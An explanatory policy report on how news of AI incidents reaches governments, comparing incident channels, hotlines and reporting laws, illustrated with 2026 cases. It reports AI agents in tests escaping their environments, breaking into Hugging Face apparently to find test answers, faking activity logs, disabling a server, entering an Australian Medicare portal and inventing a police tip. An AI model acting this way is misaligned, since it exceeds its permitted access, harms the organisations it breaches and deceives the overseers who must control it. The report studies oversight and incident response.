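# Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures to prepare before an AI crisis

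## The candidate measures and how to judge them

Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures are arrangements that governments and AI developers can set up within weeks, or keep ready, to help them handle a serious AI accident or serious misuse of AI. They don't restrict what developers can build. Most are ways of passing information, such as a company warning its government or one government warning another.

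Arms-control specialists use the term "confidence-building measure" for a step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other but lets them keep their arsenals. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, and in 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange messages at any hour. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite the 1987 centers as a model for AI. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

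An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or comes close to it. The OECD's public monitor separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it has not yet; its entry *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026) is a hazard. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, include only events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, which leaves out slow problems such as a model that gradually gets worse. A definition used for emergencies should include near misses, because a warning is most useful before harm occurs.

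### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure is a way for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to tell its own government that something has gone wrong. The company's safety or security staff send the message to a government office. In the United States, the natural recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact with these companies.

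A notification quickly alerts someone who may need to act on a current or very recent incident, while a shared incident record is a fuller account, written afterwards, that others can learn from. Suppose a company's AI system has got into someone else's network. The notification might be four lines long and partly wrong, listing the affected machines, when the incident began, and whom to call. The record might take two months and explain which safeguard failed. A government that requires notifications to be as complete as records will get its warnings late, but other companies will learn very little from a hurried notification alone.

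Specialists already use versions of this distinction. In slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the presenters separate continuous sharing for collective learning from formal notice to a designated authority. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise list notification procedures and post-incident review as separate functions. In ordinary speech, *reporting* covers both jobs, but it also suggests a legal duty, so Elmgren and Koh prefer *notification* for something voluntary. Companies, public bodies or independent groups can all keep records, for the purpose of learning and accountability, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

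Two states can set up a hotline or an incident channel. A hotline is a direct communication link between leaders or militaries for use in a crisis. An incident channel is a standing arrangement, with named contacts and procedures, through which two governments tell each other specifically about AI incidents. Foreign ministries and technical agencies are more likely than leaders or militaries to host an incident channel.

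Declarations are public statements of intent, usually made by heads of state, with no inspections or penalties. In the best-known one on AI, from November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### What makes them cheap

These measures are under consideration largely because none of them limits what a developer may train or what an army may buy. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sending a message or issuing a statement requires neither concession.

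Negotiators can also keep these measures separate from larger disputes. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed incident alerts to Chinese officials in September 2026, he left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends regular technical exchange in the wider dialogue, without trading concessions.

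A voluntary channel is also inexpensive. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, count it among the "lowest-cost instruments" available to either government. CAISI's whole annual budget is $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary published in Spanish in October 2026. A budget that size costs taxpayers little, but it may leave too few people to interpret an alert that arrives overnight.

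Setting up a channel is much easier than using it, though. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. A government that warns a rival admits that it lost control of something. The sender faces almost all of these drawbacks during the emergency, when it is least willing to accept them.

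### Why prepare them in advance

The measures have to work in the first hours of a crisis, when it is too late to design them. Someone must already know which number to call, and someone at the other end must have the authority to answer. The recipient needs a way to check that the message is genuine, and both sides need shared terms to describe what has happened. They also need an agreed threshold for how serious an event must be before notice is due, or the official on duty has to invent one. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for when an AI incident should go beyond national handling.

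Wilkinson and colleagues studied three past crises. In the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, officials could rely on existing institutions and expert contacts. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly improvised, and few lasting international arrangements came of it. The researchers conclude that decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch, which is why they are interested in ready-made drafts. Three cases, chosen because they differ, cannot prove much, and they are better evidence about the rules governments adopted afterwards than about the first day of a crisis. They do support the modest claim that people in a hurry use what is already available.

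Elmgren and Koh want the United States and China to start now on a bilateral channel for sharing news of AI incidents, because building one takes time and AI risks are growing quickly. They acknowledge one reason to wait, which is that neither country has a mature domestic system for collecting this news, and a government cannot share news of incidents it hasn't heard about.

### Three emergencies

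Whether a measure helps depends on the emergency, so it is useful to judge every measure against the same three emergencies. They differ in who learns of the emergency first and how long a warning stays useful.

**The break-in.** A developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, when the agent leaves its test environment and enters systems in another country. In a similar case, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The developer may be able to tell from its logs what the agent did and that no one ordered it. The victims see only an intruder and may suspect a foreign state. To warn them, the company has to tell its government, which has to tell the other government,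 which has to tell whoever runs the machines, and the warning can stall at any step.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous vehicle that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The Chinese military can see the vehicle but cannot tell that its presence is unintended. A warning that it was an accident would be useful for only minutes, perhaps an hour, and only if the Chinese side believed it.

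AI can bring two militaries close to a clash even when no vessel or aircraft strays off course. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes one such scare. According to a second-hand summary, Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an American analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese vessel was carrying nuclear materials, and aircraft were reportedly on their way to intercept it before anyone caught the mistake. A phone call to Beijing could have corrected the error only if someone in Washington had first doubted the chatbot's assessment.

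**The stolen model.** Thieves copy the weights of a powerful model, and a group that neither government controls starts using it, for example to attack hospitals and banks. The developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Because neither state is to blame and both are targets, their interests are closer here than in the other two emergencies. It is useful to know what the model can do and how to recognise when it is being used, and this information stays useful for days or weeks.

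### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every measure:

1. Does someone learn what they would not otherwise have known?
2. Do they learn it in time?
3. Can they act on it?
4. Would the measure still work when relations are bad?
5. What would a party lose by ignoring it?

New information about an AI incident comes from whoever holds the evidence, which is usually a company. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up (CNAS, 2025). In the break-in, the developer's logs may be the only evidence that the agent acted without orders, so a notice that includes this fact gives its recipients new information. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger is usable only if it is clear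 which data each party has at each stage. Similarly, an agreement to share news of an event has no effect if nobody is in a position to detect the event.

How quickly a measure must work varies greatly from one crisis to another. According to Elmgren and Koh, the telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That delay might be tolerable for the stolen model, but by then the stray craft would have sunk, returned home or set off a fight.

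An alert must be specific enough to act on. A list of the machines the agent has touched lets engineers disconnect them, whereas "One of our models is loose in your country" would frighten a minister without giving anyone enough information to act. The person who takes the call must also be able to recognize a usable alert, and Elmgren and Koh doubt that the staff on the existing lines have the expertise. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes could find nothing public on what either side of the new US–China channel should do once an alert arrives.

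A warning between rivals matters most when relations are bad, which is also when a government may refuse to take the call. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A company that warns its own government faces a milder version of this problem if, for instance, the two are in court against each other.

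Ignoring a measure can lead to a fine, a lost contract, embarrassment or nothing. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents, and that the White House's accord with leading companies sets no deadline for notice. Even without a penalty, a government may have reason enough to disclose its own accidents, since it can hardly expect to hear about its rival's if it stays silent. Still, favoring measures that have consequences for noncompliance conflicts with favoring low-cost ones, since voluntary measures are easy to agree to partly because they are easy to ignore.

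### Changing events and signalling

A measure changes events if it leads someone to act differently or sooner in at least one of the three emergencies. If everyone would know and do the same things without it, the measure only signals the intentions of those who adopted it.

A declaration is the obvious candidate for signalling. On 19 November 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. But an officer watching a stray craft that evening would have learned nothing about it from that statement.

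Signals can still have effects of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues think that slow multilateral meetings, though useless during an emergency, supply common language and show political will, which diplomats can draw on in private once a crisis starts. Signals can also mislead. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the US and China could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Each country might then believe the other had promised something it had not.

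One measure can do both jobs. Two governments that announce an incident channel send a signal by doing so, even if no message ever passes through it. The two effects are hard to separate afterwards because, as Ruhl notes of hotlines, most crisis communications are classified and nobody can rerun history without the line. Measures that no one has yet used in an AI emergency have no such record to consult, so judging them requires following a message step by step to find where it would stop.

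## How news of the 2026 AI incidents reached governments

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which their AI agents, during training or testing, had entered or used outside computer systems without permission. All four resemble the break-in described above. For each case, we can work out at least some of the dates when the developer, the victim, a government and the public found out.

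### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards for the test. Agents running on these models got from the test environment to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

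Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion before the AI developer did and stopped it themselves. They had already reported it to law enforcement when they announced it on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it ran on. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff had to switch to a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

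OpenAI gave its account in a technical report published in August. Its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

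In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the alarm on 19 July, but that alarm concerned OpenAI's network and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Connecting the two events took evidence from both companies.

The sources in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gave much the same order of events. They said Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI alerted it. They also put the first contact between the companies at about 20 July, which fits OpenAI's account only if the sources left out the customer enquiry. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any.

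Outside investigators have checked the attack more closely than the response to it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a forensic reconstruction by Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and draws on the agents' logs as well as Hugging Face's own. OpenAI also commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour and risks of AI models. But it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates OpenAI gives for when it discovered the attack therefore rest largely on its own word, with partial support from Hugging Face and Reuters' sources.

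OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion began, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the same kind of cyber test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. CyberScoop reports that the company will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if it is not resolved.

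It is much less clear when OpenAI told a government. Its account of the response covers executives, outside lawyers, security consultants, Hugging Face and other affected companies, but mentions no notice to any public authority. OpenAI may have sent one anyway, but ten days after the public announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to chief executive Sam Altman to request a briefing. The only notice to a government that can be dated, even approximately, came from the victim.

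### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs a portal that publishes statistics on the cost and use of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

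The best source for what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). Nobody in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a search of past training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face affair.

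OpenAI then waited 29 days. It said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address where members of the public can report security problems. The email named the affected page and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so the agency's engineers could have acted on it. But staff checked that inbox only once a day, and they saw the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours later.

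The agency began checking the claim on Monday. Analysts in its 24-hour cyber operations centre continued that night, and the security team confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The same day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

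Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, which was already 24 September in Australia. He dated the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, 84 days later, though the gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian. He called the delay unacceptable and said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

The news was late but useful. The weakness was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September, so somebody else could have found it in the meantime. A short, incomplete notice in August would have let the agency close it about a month earlier.

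### Anthropic's disclosures in July and October

Anthropic's first disclosure came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that several Claude models broke into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, in incidents going back to April. If the first took place in April, the public heard about it between 91 and 120 days later. The public sources gathered for this report do not give the dates on which Anthropic recognised the breaches, told the three organisations or told any government.

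The case disclosed in October did far less harm. Anthropic was testing how well its models could use websites, some real and some simulated. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official confirmed one model had submitted 20 US visa applications on the department's live site. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Calling this an AI incident is a stretch, since nothing came close to serious harm, but the news still had to get from a developer to a government.

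Reports disagree about when the model filed the 20 visa applications. The official quoted by PJ Media said it filed 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article based on other press reports, also dates the single application to May 2026 but puts the other 19 in August 2026. The official's dates are more likely to be right because they come more directly from the department. They also imply a much longer delay before Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October 2026.

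The company has not given a date for finding the forms. It says it found most such cases in a review of transcripts (stored records of what its models did) that began in July. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, looking for incidents as serious as the summer's, and only later turned to milder cases on ordinary websites.

The same review gives firmer dates for another case. On 18 July a Claude model under test invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a Philadelphia website, where a spam filter caught it before any detective read it. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

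### Where the time went

The table shows the four main cases. Dates for the Medicare case are Australian, and a question mark means that none of the accounts cited here gives the date.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | US visa forms (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | 19 forms in August 2025 or August 2026; 1 form in May 2026 |
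| Developer recognised it | 20 July | By 12 August | ? | ? |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | ? | 8 October |
| A government first heard | By 16 July, from the victim | 10 September | ? | 8 October |
| Public disclosure | 16 July (victim); 21 July (developer) | 24 September | 30 July | By 10 October |
| Days from event to recognition | 9 | At most 54 | ? | ? |
| Days from recognition to the developer's notice to a government | ? | At least 29 | ? | ? |
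| Days from event to a government hearing | At most 5 | 83 | ? | May form: 130–160. August forms: 403–433 if 2025, 38–68 if 2026 |

These numbers are a poor way to rank the companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found the visa forms, largely by searching old records. A company that searches further back will find older cases and look slower than one that doesn't search at all. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

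**Late detection** accounts for most of the delay wherever the dates allow a comparison. At Hugging Face it accounts for all nine days between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's warning, because OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case it accounts for up to 54 of the 83 days. A better reporting channel would not have saved any of that time, because the developer had not yet detected anything to report.

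The warning of 27 June is an exception, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving inside the company two weeks before the agents attacked anyone outside it. If OpenAI had been required to report attempts to escape from a test, and not only successful attacks, a government could have learned of the problem then. It could have asked why the tests were still running, though it could not have warned Hugging Face, which nobody had yet identified as a target.

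The most likely explanation for the 29-day delay in the Medicare case is that OpenAI had no duty to report it. OpenAI already knew which system the agent had entered, but no deadline forced it to send what it had, and it chose to treat its first warning like a finished record. The delay at Hugging Face may have raised a different legal problem, because Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

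Still, OpenAI sometimes moved quickly without any deadline that its report mentions. On 5 July its responders discovered that agents had exploited a flaw in software made by the company JFrog, and they told JFrog the next day. Security teams have long-established habits of reporting flaws to the companies that can fix them, and OpenAI used the product itself, so it also had its own reason to hurry. Hugging Face had already gone public about its incident and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, while in the Medicare case nobody outside OpenAI knew that anything had happened, so no one would have noticed another month of silence.

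**The lack of a known recipient** added up to nine more days of delay after OpenAI finally wrote. The email went to a part of the Australian government that dealt with software flaws, so staff there treated it as a flaw report and first checked that the flaw was real. The report looked routine, and they had no obvious reason to rush it to the prime minister's office. If OpenAI had had a named contact at the Signals Directorate or the AI Safety Institute, its message would have gone straight to people it instead took five to nine days to reach. Weekends made things worse, as they probably did at Hugging Face, where the attackers spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face staff have since changed the alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day.

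**A recipient in another country** is the hardest cause of delay to isolate. Anthropic took nine days to tell police in its own country about the false tip, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a much more serious event, but the companies and incidents differ too much to attribute the gap to the recipient's location. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency whose system its agent had entered, and none of the accounts cited here mentions the US government passing a message to the Australian government. A channel between governments, such as the one the United States and China agreed to create, would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had told the US government first.

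## How a developer notifies its own government

OpenAI probably broke no American reporting law when it kept the Medicare breach to itself for at least 29 days, since it had no clear federal duty to report it. California, the European Union and China do have reporting laws, and New York and Illinois will add theirs at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Since October 2026, the Trump administration has also demanded immediate notice from developers, though no statute requires it.

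The steps are the same under any of these arrangements. The developer detects an event and its staff classify it. If the event crosses the legal threshold, a deadline starts, and the developer sends a notice to an office that may or may not be able to act on it.

### Detection and classification

AI agents are harder to monitor than ordinary software because they can interfere with the evidence. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under the federal practices of October 2026, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises, developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, keep agents away from the logs, and plant "canaries", which reveal when an agent has left its boundaries.

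Sometimes someone other than the developer is monitoring the model when an incident happens. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In such a case, the lab may have the best evidence, while any legal duty to report falls on the developer. Freely downloadable models leave a larger gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would have that worm's logs, so requiring frontier developers to report incidents wouldn't produce a warning.

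When an alarm goes off, someone on shift has to decide what it means. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert of 27 June. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines terms for making that decision. A control incident is one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

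By these definitions, the cases in May and June when agents reached the internet from OpenAI's closed tests were at least near-misses, and probably incidents. But the practices leave severity scoring partly to future work, so each company still decides which incidents are serious. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Employees in California who think a manager has played down an event have one protected route, because large developers there must let staff disclose perceived catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

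### The threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The statute lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
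- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. This is partly because lawmakers weakened an earlier duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If thieves copied a model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, unless the theft also met one of the other tests.

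At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He is clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth is more arguable. The agents deceived their developer, OpenAI, by faking logs. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for evaluations didn't apply. The state would still have to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

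Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets this definition. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, sets a deadline for reporting them. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office.

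China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, require operators of networks in China to report serious damage to those networks, whatever caused it. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a bank, the bank would have to report it, but the developer would have to report only if its own network suffered enough damage. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, but this duty doesn't cover an agent breaking into computers.

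| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | China: incident reporting measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 November 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Operators of networks in China |
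| Threshold | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California's | "Serious incident"; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | A "relatively major" incident or worse, such as a leak of 1 million people's data or direct losses of 5 million yuan |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for most others |
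| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour cases, a police or public safety agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace office for most others |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

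Fischer and Presta write that Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour window and essentially the same definition as New York's law. California defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### The deadline

The gap between four hours and 15 days partly reflects what each legislature expects the notice to contain. In China the operator first sends only a notification, then files a fuller report after dealing with the event. The EU's code likewise separates an initial report from later updates and a final one. SB 53 has no second stage, but its form is short. It covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A duty officer could fill that in within an hour, so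 most of the 15 days must be for deciding whether to send it.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how many days it allows. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that hasn't classified an event as critical can say the deadline never started. The rule also makes it slightly risky to search old records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, because each discovery starts a new deadline.

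If the law had required notice of near-misses, counting from the 27 June alert at OpenAI, a 72-hour deadline would have informed the government by 30 June, 11 days before agents began attacking Hugging Face. A seven-day deadline would have informed it by 4 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, the notice could have arrived as late as 12 July, the second day of the attack.

### Who receives the notice

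California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't let it give developers orders, though the attorney general can seek a fine. The EU's AI Office can do more. It judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Fischer and Presta describe as an inquiry into the incident itself. The investigation will help the AI Office understand the attack, but it doesn't protect anyone who was in immediate danger, because OpenAI had already told Hugging Face.

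None of these laws requires the developer to tell the victim. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to notify California's government, and the Australian government would have heard only if someone in California or Washington forwarded the message. The October practices do include notifying affected parties, even those whose systems the agent only passed through, but the practices are voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims dangerously exposed.

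An American developer can report to several federal agencies. Under the practices, it first makes any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement. It can then volunteer details to NSA and to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is a poor arrangement for an overnight emergency, because staff must work out which reports the law requires before they contact CAISI, the office that knows most about AI models.

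That office is also weak. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, below Lee and Hedlin's figure of $15 million. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office. This might get their warnings to people with power faster, but it might also discourage them from passing on news that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours.

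### Washington's demands since October

Anthropic's disclosure of the visa forms on 8 October 2026 led to the first federal demand for incident reporting. Within days, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force Trump had just created, announced that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no sanction and no way to check compliance.

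The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. If the task force's 120-day period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027.

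NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices the next day. These cover less than Michael's system because they leave out cases where an attacker made the model misbehave, but they go further on evidence. They recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, model weights and records of the actions a system blocked, and that voluntary reports explain why the agent acted as it did. This information is better suited to an incident record than to a notification.

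Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December the administration and six companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include no deadline for telling the government about an incident. Developers thus know that the White House expects immediate notice, but not how serious an event must be to require it or how many hours "immediate" allows.

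### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

The **AI Incident Reporting Act** is the simplest. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and Commerce would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill leaves the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds, to Commerce, which would first consult developers and other experts.

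Moran also introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

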